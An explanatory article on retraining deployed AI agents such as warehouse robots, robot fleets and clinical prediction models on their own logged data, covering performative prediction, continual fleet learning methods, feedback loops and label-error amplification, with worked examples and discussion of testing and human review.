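# Retraining Deployed AI Agents on the Data They Generate

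## What does it mean for an agent to be retrained on its own data?

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps. Warehouse robots, driverless cars and coding assistants are all examples. The robot's observations come from a sensor stream, which is a continuous flow of camera images, joint positions and machine readings. The coding assistant observes the outputs of software tools and the reactions of users. The agent uses a learned rule, called a policy, to turn observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and the numbers inside the network, called weights, determine how the agent behaves.

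Most developers train the weights and freeze them before deploying the agent. A deployed agent produces records of what it sensed, what it did and what followed. These records are self-generated data, and a developer can train the next version of the agent on them. That version then produces the records used to train the one after it, creating a feedback loop. This is called automatic retraining if the weights change on a schedule or in response to a trigger, without a person approving each update.

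Robots with learned policies already serve paying customers. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Polish company Nomagic has installed a vision-language-action model in robots in live warehouses. The model is a single network that takes in images and written instructions and outputs movements. The company says the robots now need human help about half as often.

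### One warehouse robot, eight steps

The loop has eight steps. The robot senses, acts and logs the episode. The episode receives a label, and some episodes go into a training set. Training produces a new version, which developers or their software test and then release. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes all eight steps for Robin, an Amazon robot arm that lifts packages off a conveyor belt and sets them on small mobile robots. The part of Robin that learned from its own picks was a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, but the steps are the same.

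Robin senses the pile with a colour camera and a depth camera, and software divides the image into separate packages. The system generates many possible picks, each with a contact point, an angle and a choice among eight suction cups. The learned model estimates how likely each pick is to succeed, and the arm carries out the highest-ranked one that it can reach without a collision. The log keeps the images, the type of arm, the station and the outcome. The label records whether the package reached the mobile robot, and no person has to watch for this. A later Amazon study, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025), relied on the workcell's own perception system to detect missed picks.

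About 94% of picks succeeded, so a random sample would have held few failures to learn from. The 2023 team therefore selected failures at a higher rate, ending with 59,646 of them among roughly 395,000 picks. It then trained the model and tested it on picks it had held back. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one. For picks near the centre of a package, the score was 0.725 with older data and 0.755 with newer data, but the newer set was also much larger, so recency may not explain all of the improvement. The team then ran a trial on a small share of the fleet's work, with more than a million picks for each method. Picks succeeded 92.28% of the time with hand-written ranking rules and 93.73% with the best learned ranking. The team released a learned ranking to the fleet, which used it on more than 200 million packages.

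### Why the data depend on the model

In ordinary training, a developer collects a set of examples and fits a model to it, and the model has no effect on what the examples contain. The records from Robin, Amazon's robot arm, are different because the way the arm picked packages determined which picks were logged. For years Amazon had programmed its robots to pick near the centre of a package, so the log held few picks from elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested models on picks placed anywhere on a package. Training on a larger, newer set of centre picks brought no improvement over the old set (0.802 against 0.807), but replacing about a tenth of the newer set with picks from random positions raised the score to 0.848.

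In symbols, version $k$ of an agent has weights $\theta_k$. Its work produces data $D_k$, and training on $D_k$ gives $\theta_{k+1}$. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, wrote the distribution of the data as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, a function of the weights in use, and retraining as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

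Here $Z$ is one record and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ fits it. Ordinary supervised learning uses the same formula with a fixed $\mathcal{D}$ in place of $\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)$. The data's dependence on the weights is easier to see for robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots that share one policy, defines its objective as $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[y(\tau)]$, the chance of success $y$ over episodes $\tau$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. Robots in that fleet may run different versions of the policy at the same time, so a real training set can mix data from several values of $k$.

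In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining settles on a model that doesn't have the smallest possible error on the data it brings about. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and an outcome $Y$ equals 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameter. Here $\mu$ is the real link between feature and outcome, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the model's prediction affects the outcome, as when a bank predicts default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fitting the data from version $k$ by least squares gives $\theta_{k+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_k$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and a start at zero, successive values of $\theta$ are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, converging to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$, where retraining returns the same model. The model with the smallest error on the data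 it brings about has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33.

Retraining sometimes never settles. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and if a small change in the weights causes only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining a neural-network policy will converge. The theorem also assumes that the same model would produce the same kind of data whenever it is deployed, but conditions in a warehouse, for example, differ between June and December.

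### Which parts run without a person

Three steps in the loop can be automated: data collection (including labelling and selection), training, and release. A company can automate any one of them and leave the others to its staff, but people who describe a product as "self-learning" tend not to distinguish between them.

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, describes a manual process and an automated one, at opposite ends of the range. In the manual process, data scientists do each step by hand, and a new version comes out perhaps a couple of times a year. In the automated process, training starts on a set date, or when new data arrives, performance falls or the statistics of the inputs shift. Software then checks the data, trains a candidate (a new version that has not yet replaced the one in use), compares it with the current version and puts it into service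 if it does better. These automatic checks, known as validation gates, do the work of a human reviewer.

How much can go wrong depends mainly on which of the three steps (collection, training and release) are automatic. A false label or a bad candidate model can do harm only when a robot runs the resulting weights. Automatic collection alone is therefore fairly low-risk, since an engineer still decides what to train on and what to release. Automatic training produces candidates that nobody planned in detail, but a person still decides whether to release them. If release is automatic too, a fault in one night's data can reach every robot in the fleet by morning, and the retrained robots then produce the next night's data.

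A person can be part of the retraining loop without judging new versions of the agent. In the 96-robot fleet, human operators marked each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but their task did not include judging the updated weights that went back to the robots as training continued. Requiring an engineer to sign off on each release also does little if the engineer sees only an average success rate.

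### Weights, memory and the current session

An agent can change its behaviour without any retraining. If Robin's successor drops three glossy bags in a row and adjusts its grip on the fourth, it may be using information held only in the current session. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot policy that works this way. The policy takes in its own recent observations, actions and rewards, and its success rate improves during deployment while its weights stay fixed. If the operator clears that history, the original behaviour returns.

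The robot might instead save a note to memory, such as "use more suction cups on glossy bags", and look it up next week. The note outlasts the session, but it is stored outside the network, where an engineer can read and delete it. Retraining on data from the dropped bags changes the network's weights, which may also affect how the robot handles cardboard boxes.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains why this distinction matters for repair. If a stored document causes harm, someone can remove it, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights. The developer can go back to an earlier version, though the agent then loses everything useful it has learned since. A bad note in saved memory can still make an agent with good weights behave badly, and a test of the weights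 alone would miss it.

Retraining schedules also vary. With periodic batches, the developer trains on a day's or a month's records and produces a distinct, numbered candidate that can be held for testing. With continuous updates, the weights change while the agent works. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot differs from the version that evaluators tested, but there has been no new release to prompt another test.

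A practical drawback of batches is that somebody must store the data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that use sensor readings from Bosch factories to guide maintenance, across 25 product configurations over five years. Machines in such factories often produce too much data to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly. But if a model is trained only on the newest configuration, it may lose what it had learned about older ones that are still in production. Methods designed to learn from new data while preserving old skills lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

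### The case for agents that never stop learning

As the Bosch factories show, the most obvious reason for such loops is that a frozen model can't adapt when conditions change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) generalize this argument in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and feedback, adjusting its policy to raise a reward, which is a score computed from an outcome or a user's reaction. The usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", is to stop this process at deployment and resume it only after performance has dropped.

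Conditions change after deployment for four reasons. First, the agent changes its own surroundings. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves across town, which changes the drivers available for the next assignment. Second, surroundings change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as seasons, markets and wear. At Amazon, worn suction cups accounted for a sizeable share of failed picks. Third, goals change when a regulator issues a new rule or a company shifts its priorities. Fourth, some situations are new to the agent because no finite period of training can cover everything in a large world. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which covers a fleet of 16 two-armed robots, makes a similar point about human demonstrations, which cannot fully capture the rare failures that robots meet at work.

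An agent that reached the best possible policy could stop learning, as a checkers program did once its makers had solved the game. In most real settings, agents lack the capacity, computing power or time to reach that policy. Behdin and colleagues therefore argue that if a trustworthy reward signal still arrives after deployment, an agent that keeps using it will outperform one that ignores it. They do not insist on this claim where feedback is missing or misleading, as it may be for a vacuum cleaner in a private home.

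Their evidence includes a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, on which a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They also cite Lyft's matching system, which updates itself from live results and added more than $30 million a year in revenue, and Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version of Cursor Tab and collecting the data for its next update takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor Tab came to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These gains are real, but the Cursor figures do not separate the benefit of training on user reactions from the benefit of doing it every two hours.

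A developer could object that regular retraining already keeps agents up to date. Behdin and colleagues accept that this counts as learning, but they would rather have the agent decide when and how to update than have a human trigger it. This preference is contentious because the four reasons all support learning after deployment, and a team that retrains weekly and reviews each candidate can respond to all four, if more slowly. The case for removing the reviewer also requires showing that the delay does more harm than the review prevents. That may be true in some markets, but it is much less obvious for a robot arm working beside people.

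They also address the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly in advance. They reply that a fixed policy decays in a changing world or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is fair, but it doesn't settle whether freezing a policy is more dangerous than letting it update. Lyft's engineers ran extensive trials that switched between the old and new systems before the worldwide launch, and remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

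### Untested behaviour

Suppose a warehouse arm retrains overnight on the day's picks. By morning it has learned to press soft bags against the side wall of the conveyor until the suction cups seal. The perception system records more successful picks on average, so the software releases the new version, though no engineer has watched the grip. The grip may be an improvement for bags of clothes but not for thin cartons of glassware.

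The grip is untested behaviour, or what a new version does in situations that no test or engineer has covered. The term does not imply that the behaviour is bad. A frozen agent also has plenty of untested behaviour, but its gaps in coverage stay the same, and engineers can fill them over months of observation. Each retraining can open new gaps and may also change behaviour that somebody had already checked, which is why the Oxford piece describes test results as having a half-life.

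Li and colleagues documented a small problem related to the imaginary grip in Amazon's 2025 experiment. They trained a model to adjust picks to raise their predicted success, and compared it with the older method over two million picks in test workcells. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, but the rate at which the arm lifted two or more packages at once rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. The team thought this was probably because a better grip also picks up neighbouring packages more easily. The success model had learned only from missed picks, so its training did not count double picks as failures. The engineers noticed the increase because they had decided beforehand to track double picks too.

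## How do robot fleets retrain while they work?

Amazon's engineers retrained Robin's pick model in batches and ran a trial before each wider release. Since late 2025, research teams have run the same kind of loop on much larger vision-language-action models. Their systems differ mainly in how long each cycle takes and how much of the work people still do. In the fastest system, a working robot can receive new weights within seconds of their publication.

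### Retraining in rounds

RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is the slowest of these methods. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. In each round, the policy's weights stay fixed while the robots attempt a task. Some attempts run without help, and in others an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The team then trains a new policy on all the data collected so far and installs it for the next round.

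A label for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements helped. RECAP therefore trains a second network, called a value function, to look at any moment in an attempt and estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The reward is $-1$ for every step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failure, so the value $V$ rises as the robot gets closer to success. The method then compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

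$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $r$ is the reward and $A$ is the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, so $V = -100$. If the robot works for 30 steps and then has 50 to go, the advantage is $-30 - 50 + 100 = 20$, because it has saved 20 steps. If it fumbles during those 30 steps and then has 120 to go, the advantage is $-30 - 120 + 100 = -50$.

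The policy trains on both good and bad movements. A short text in its input marks whether each movement's advantage was high enough to count as positive. At work, the robot always receives the "positive" marker, so it produces the kind of movement that had that marker in training. Human corrections always count as positive, which is reasonable only if the experts correct well. On espresso and mixed laundry, the two hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The team ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight, and a factory used the boxes the robot assembled for real packaging.

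Each round starts from the same pre-trained weights, not from the previous round's policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds. Their published procedure doesn't include a test between rounds. But because it produces one finished policy at a time, and a single round was often enough for a large improvement, a developer would have time to test each candidate.

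### From rounds to a continuous stream

A robot trained in rounds keeps making the same mistake until the round ends. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that removes this wait. The system connected ten two-armed robots to a cloud training server. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all using one shared policy.

Each robot runs the latest policy it has, stores the episode locally, and uploads it when it ends, including any stretch in which a person took control. Meanwhile the cloud server, called the learner, keeps drawing batches of training examples from a mixture of new episodes and older human demonstrations. It adjusts the weights after each batch and publishes them every 25 training steps. The robots usually receive them within seconds to tens of seconds. To keep the download small, the learner leaves the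 language part of the network frozen and sends only the parts it trains, which total about 780 megabytes.

A robot waits for a safe point, such as the gap between two episodes, before switching to the new weights. Otherwise, an episode could begin under one policy and end under another, which would make it misleading training data about both.

The mixture of old and new data determines how quickly the policy moves away from its starting point. Every task gets an equal share of the training examples. Within a task, the share of new data is

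$$\omega_{\text{on}} = \frac{e^{\alpha \bar{l}_{\text{on}}}}{e^{\alpha \bar{l}_{\text{on}}} + e^{\bar{l}_{\text{off}}}},$$

where $\bar{l}_{\text{on}}$ and $\bar{l}_{\text{off}}$ are the policy's average losses on new and old data over the last 200 steps, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that favours new data. If both losses were 1 and $\alpha$ were 2, for example, new data would make up 73% of the mixture. The share grows when the policy fits the new episodes badly. Pan and colleagues limited it to between 20% and 80%, so at least a fifth of the examples for each task come from the old demonstrations. They still list the learning of new skills without forgetting old ones as an open problem.

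In the main experiment, an operator took control when a robot was about to fail, and the policy learned to imitate the correction. This method is called HG-DAgger. The team also ran RECAP in the same system, which let the policy learn from task rewards as well as corrections.

After three hours, the version with HG-DAgger succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials across the three kinds of task. The grocery figure may be inflated, because a typical training session included about 70% of the objects used in the test. A more informative test started with a policy trained on only half of the available demonstrations. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

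The gap makes sense because a robot's data depend on its policy. People demonstrating a task rarely get into the awkward positions that a flawed policy leads a robot into. In laundry folding, for instance, the robot often missed its grasp several times in a row, and corrections made at those moments soon reduced the problem. Using more robots also meant running into such situations sooner. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success on grocery restocking, while four took 72.

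### Learning from attempts that nobody corrected

HG-DAgger needs an operator who is ready to take over, and one operator can watch only a limited number of robots. *Learning While Deploying*, published in May 2026, builds on SOP's infrastructure but also trains robots on attempts in which nobody intervened, including failures. Four of its 16 robots restocked groceries. The other 12 were split evenly among brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, which typically took three to five minutes per attempt.

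Training began with 652.5 hours of recorded data. About half were human demonstrations, and the rest were attempts by earlier policies and "play" sessions in which operators deliberately explored ways a task could go wrong. The robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data, while the learner drew roughly half of each batch from the old data and half from the new. Each episode ended with a success or failure label, and operators could take over when they thought a robot needed correcting.

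The method has two parts. The first is a critic, a network that scores how promising a movement is in a given situation. A successful episode earns a reward of 1 at the end, and everything else earns 0. The critic has to spread that reward back over thousands of steps, so that a successful cup of tea also raises the score of picking up the pot correctly. It does this by learning to match the target

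$$y = r_t + \gamma^{H}\, \mathrm{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+H})\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward earned during a movement of $H$ steps and $\gamma$, set just below 1, slightly discounts later rewards. The last term scores the situation $s_{t+H}$ to which the movement leads.

For this last term, the system learns the whole distribution of scores and takes a high point in it, the $\tau$-quantile, because an average would undervalue situations where only a few recorded movements scored well. Suppose the records contain ten movements from similar situations, eight with scores near 0.1 and two with scores near 0.9. The average is 0.26, while the 90th percentile is about 0.9, which reflects the good movements in the records. When the distribution shows a lot of uncertainty, the system uses a lower quantile, because a high score is then more likely to be an overestimate.

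The second part uses these scores to change the policy. The target is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's score for movement $a$ in situation $s$, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts, and $\pi_\beta$ is a frozen policy learned from human demonstrations. Movements with high scores become more common. But a movement that the frozen policy would almost never make stays rare unless its score is very high, which ties the new policy to human behaviour. The policy produces each movement by starting with random noise and refining it in several stages, and training through all the stages at once is expensive and unstable. A technique called adjoint matching avoids this by working out a separate small correction for each stage.

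The finished policy scored 0.95 on average across the eight tasks. A policy that only imitated demonstrations scored 0.76, and RECAP and HG-DAgger each scored 0.85. The new method scored 0.88 after training on recorded data alone, so the four hours of live work added 0.07. Most of that gain came from the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

On the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure, so these scores are not quite success rates. A robot could score 0.9 at making tea and still spoil some of the pots. The comparison with RECAP also needs care, because the team adapted RECAP to train one policy on all eight tasks, ran it for two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, and did not give it the play sessions. The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is a cleaner comparison, but the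 live stage added new data as well as frequent updates, so the gain can't be attributed to speed alone.

The learner sent new weights to all the robots every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a finished episode typically reached the learner after 41 seconds, and published weights typically reached a robot after 38 seconds. Data from one robot's poor performance could therefore begin to influence the other 15 within minutes.

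### Robots that copy their own successes

In October 2026, a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI published Collective Experience Learning, a method that needs no expert corrections once the robots have a reasonable starting policy. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, experts first trained a policy for each task, using demonstrations and then HG-DAgger. After that, operators marked episodes as passes or failures, reset the scene and watched for danger, but the robots supplied all the movements the policy learned from.

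The policy in this system runs on cloud servers, not on the robots. The robots send camera images and joint positions to the servers, which send back instructions for about a second of movement at a time. The learner updates the policy on those servers every 500 training steps.

A policy can improve by copying only its own successes, because good choices are more common among successes than among all attempts. Suppose a robot uses grips A and B equally often, and A works in 90% of attempts and B in 30%. Out of 100 attempts, 60 succeed, 45 with A and 15 with B. A policy that imitates those 60 will use A three times out of four and succeed 75% of the time. After another round, it will use A 90% of the time and succeed 84% of the time.

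The general version of this argument uses $J(\theta)$, the policy's chance of success with weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = J(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)\;\Big|\;\text{success}\Big].$$

The left side is the change in the weights that raises the chance of success fastest. The expectation on the right is the change that makes the movements $A_t$ in successful episodes more likely, given the observations $o_t$. The two point in the same direction, so a small enough step towards imitating successes also raises the chance of success. This holds when the successes come from the current policy. The real system takes many steps and replays successes from older versions, so the result explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

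The system uses failures to choose which successes to replay, but the policy never imitates the failed movements. Replaying every success equally would waste effort on parts of the task that the robot has already mastered. When an episode fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end and searches the stored successes for stretches with similar camera views and joint positions. It keeps the ten closest matches, extends each by a second on either side and samples them more often in training. In phone packaging, for example, after the lid toppled off the box in one attempt, the system retrieved episodes in which a robot had placed the lid correctly.

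Every successful movement carries a priority $w$, and its chance of selection is proportional to that priority. After each search, the system updates it as

$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + (\text{fraction of the movement inside a matched stretch}).$$

New movements start with a priority of 0.5. The priority of a movement that matched every failure would climb towards $1/(1-0.88)$, or about 8.3, while the priority of one that stopped matching would halve after five or six searches. Training therefore shifts as the fleet's problems change. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when the system replayed successes at random.

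The team tested each final policy 120 times on two robots of the same model that had contributed no training data. The table shows the results for the largest fleet used on each task and for people operating the robots by remote control.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After retraining | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
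| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The human figures are a poor basis for comparison because the six operators varied so much. On phone packaging, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19. The improvement over the starting policies is more convincing, especially on phone charging and phone packaging, and it held on robots that the policy had never controlled. But each task had its own policy, and the tests involved only one model of robot.

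Pass/fail labels take less skill than expert corrections, but they still take a lot of work. In one day, the fleet of 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes, or about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. People had to label an episode every two and a half seconds on average, as well as reset the scenes. A fleet could learn without people only if software could also judge the outcomes, as Robin's perception system did for missed picks.

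### Are faster updates better?

The published intervals of 25, 50 and 500 training steps are hard to compare because the data and computing time per step can differ between systems. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested the interval directly, again with 16 robots on phone packaging. The success rate was 86.7% when the policy was updated every 500 steps, 80.0% at every 1,500 steps and 75.0% at every 100. The suggested explanation is that long intervals leave the robots working with an outdated policy, while very short ones leave too little time to gather experience with each version.

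With 120 trials per setting, the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could easily be chance. The drop at 100 steps is less likely to be chance, though each setting had only one trained policy. The results don't support always updating a fleet as often as its network allows.

Fleet size mattered more. Each robot in the phone-packaging experiments collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more experience to learn from. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Its success rate fell to 50.8% after retraining with four robots and to 70.8% with eight, and improved only with 16 or more. Retraining also lowered success on phone charging with two robots, from 60.0% to 40.0%, and on stool assembly with eight, from 81.7% to 75.0%. The team suspects that small fleets had too few varied successes to match their failures.

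So the same algorithm, with the same kind of labels, can make a policy much better or much worse. In the runs that went badly, the robots used the updated weights throughout training, and the 120-trial tests came only after it ended.

### What happens between training and broadcast

The published algorithms of *SOP* and *Learning While Deploying* send new weights to the robots without testing them first. They don't compare the new weights with the old ones and have no way to reject them. In *SOP*, the learner draws a batch, updates the weights and streams them to all the robots. In *Learning While Deploying*, the learner deploys the latest policy every 50 training steps. *Collective Experience Learning* also sends out weights according to a step count.

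These systems do have other safeguards, mostly for the data. Learning While Deploying, for instance, retries failed uploads so that no episode goes missing. Collective Experience Learning checks which program requested each movement, because a movement computed in the cloud may arrive after the robot's control program has crashed and restarted. Without this check, the robot would move according to a scene that no longer exists, and the training data would pair the movement with the wrong images without raising an error. Neither safeguard would catch a policy that learned a bad habit from accurate records.

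In these experiments, people provided the protection that the algorithms lacked. Operators could take control of the robots in SOP and Learning While Deploying, and they monitored safety in Collective Experience Learning. The training sessions lasted three to eight hours. Leaving out a formal test is reasonable under those conditions, and the omission doesn't show how companies run commercial fleets. Learning While Deploying acknowledges that its method does not explicitly model safety during execution, and says that reliable deployment will require this. The three 2026 systems all ran on AgiBot's robots and involved its researchers, so they are not independent evidence about the field.

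Amazon took a different approach with its commercial Robin fleet, according to its published account, and ran a large trial before the wider release. The improvement in success rate was small, from 92.28% to 93.73%. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes nearly 5,000 attempts with each version. That would take the 96-robot fleet a whole day. A run of Collective Experience Learning that used all 10,000 steps in its training schedule would produce 20 versions in seven or eight hours, far too many to test this way.

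Large drops in performance take far fewer attempts to detect. About 40 attempts with each version would usually reveal a fall like the one from 79.2% to 50.8%, and 96 robots can complete them in a few minutes. A fleet that updates several times an hour could therefore test for serious damage before each broadcast, but it would have to update less often to catch small regressions.

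## Why can an agent get worse by learning from its own data?

The four-robot fleet in the phone-packaging experiments probably got worse because it had too little varied experience. But more experience doesn't always help. An agent's behaviour determines what its records contain, so the records can have the same gaps or errors as the agent. Retraining on them can then make those gaps or errors worse, and the usual scores may not show it.

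### Outcomes that the log leaves out

A log records what happened after the actions an agent took, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a robot has two grips for a new kind of bag. Grip A works 80% of the time and grip B works 90% of the time. B fails twice in its first five attempts, and the robot switches permanently to A, which has the better record. A grip as good as B will fail at least twice in five attempts about 8% of the time, so this is ordinary bad luck, but the robot can't discover this without trying B again. A million more picks with A would make the estimate for A very precise but leave the estimate for B at 60%.

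Small differences can also grow. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a result by Ensign and colleagues (2018). If a city sends police patrols wherever patrols have discovered crime, the district with slightly more crime eventually gets all of them. In a simplified version, two districts start with equal patrols, one has 10% more crime, and each week's patrols are divided in proportion to the previous week's discoveries. The higher-crime district has 2.6 times as many patrols as the other after ten weeks and 117 times as many after fifty, although its crime rate is still only 10% higher.

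Missing outcomes can even reverse a conclusion. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, recall a model that rated pneumonia patients as lower-risk if they had asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals already treated them more aggressively, and the model had no data on how they would have done with ordinary care. A hospital that treated them less because of the model would have put them in danger.

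The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action the agent doesn't rank highest. For example, Amazon's random picks improved Robin's predictions for the rest of the package. A failed pick usually does a warehouse little harm, but Adam and colleagues rejected random decisions for hospitals, partly because clinicians would stop trusting a model that gave different answers for similar patients. Exploration therefore works best when mistakes do little harm, so the largest gaps in the data remain where errors are most serious.

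### Errors that come back as labels

The damage is more direct when an agent's decision also determines the label. In a simplified example, a factory robot inspects 10,000 parts a day, 200 of them defective. It removes 180 of the defective parts (90%) and passes the other 20. Technicians check only the parts it removes, and the log lists every part it passes as good, including the 20 defective ones. The developer trains each new version on the latest log alone.

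If every new version catches 90% of the kinds of defect that the log labels as defects, and none of the rest, the second version catches 90% of 90%, or 81%, of the real defects. The third catches 72.9% and the fourth 65.6%. But when the developer tests the second version on the first version's log, it finds 162 of the 180 labelled defects, a score of 90%. Every later version gets the same score on its predecessor's log. The number of logged defects also falls, from 180 a day with the first version to 131 with the fourth, which a manager could easily mistake for better manufacturing.

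Now suppose that a person examines a random 5% of the passed parts, about 490 a day, and adds the correct labels to the log. If $d_k$ is the share of defects that version $k$ catches and $a$ is the share of passed parts in the audit, then

$$d_{k+1} = 0.9\,[\,d_k + a(1-d_k)\,].$$

| Version | True detection, no audit | Defects missed per day, no audit | Score against the log | True detection with audit | Missed defects found in 20 days of audits |
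|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20 | 90% | 90% | 20 |
| 2 | 81% | 38 | 90% | 81.5% | 37 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 54 | 90% | 74.1% | 52 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 69 | 90% | 67.9% | 64 |

The audit barely slows the decline in detection. With 5% of passed parts audited, detection would eventually level off at 31%, and even with half of them audited, at 82%. But the audit lets the developer see the problem, because it turns up more than three times as many missed defects under the fourth version as under the first. Each audited part represents 20 passed ones, so the developer can also estimate how many defects the robot misses each day and calculate its true detection rate.

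The example is pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that finding one missed defect teaches the next version nothing about the others, but one photograph of a hairline crack might help it catch many more. Most developers would also keep their original, properly checked data. And customers return faulty parts, although usually too late to label that month's log.

The speed of the decline depends on how closely the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), proved that bias grows slowly if a model is well calibrated, which here would mean flagging about 1.8% of parts when 1.8% of the training labels are defects. The inspection robot doesn't meet this condition because it flags only nine-tenths of the parts labeled defective in the log, so the proportion it flags shrinks with each retraining.

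### Hospital models that change the treatment

Researchers have studied this problem closely in hospitals, where a model's warning can change the treatment and therefore the outcome. In 2020, Adam and colleagues simulated it with a model that predicted which patients would die, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about a tenth of which ended in death. They assumed that a doctor who believed a false warning would give palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient would die and the false warning would be recorded as correct. The experiment only changed labels in these old records.

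In one run, the model began with a false-alarm rate of 20%, meaning that it flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. The team updated it 50 times, and after each update reset the alarm threshold to give a 20% rate on the accumulated records. On separate patients with correct labels, the false-alarm rate kept rising. AUC, the ranking score that Amazon's team used for Robin's picks, stayed stable because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. That order hardly changed, but the threshold moved so that the model flagged more survivors.

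The team also compared a model frozen after the first two years of data with one retrained every year. The retrained model did much better with clean labels, but the frozen model did better when false warnings could turn into deaths. The effect was weaker if doctors followed only some of the warnings, so sceptical users offer some protection that a fully automatic system lacks.

In a second simulation study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that discarding old data was one choice that made the damage worse. In tests on income records, frequent updates did more harm than infrequent ones when the model trained only on a sliding window of recent records. When it trained on all the data, including the original training set, the frequency of updates made no significant difference. Large networks also deteriorated faster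 than simple models when the false-alarm rate was high, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

Three methods for finding the wrong labels afterwards did no better than chance on a set of credit records. On the hospital data, leaving out every new patient whom the model had flagged worked best, but this crude remedy discards many correct labels along with the false ones. Adam and colleagues also point out that a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions that clinicians don't see, can't detect error amplification, because unseen predictions can't change how patients are treated.

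Correct warnings can spoil the data too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The hospital's records show a patient who had every sign of danger but no bad outcome, and a model trained on many such records will underestimate the danger.

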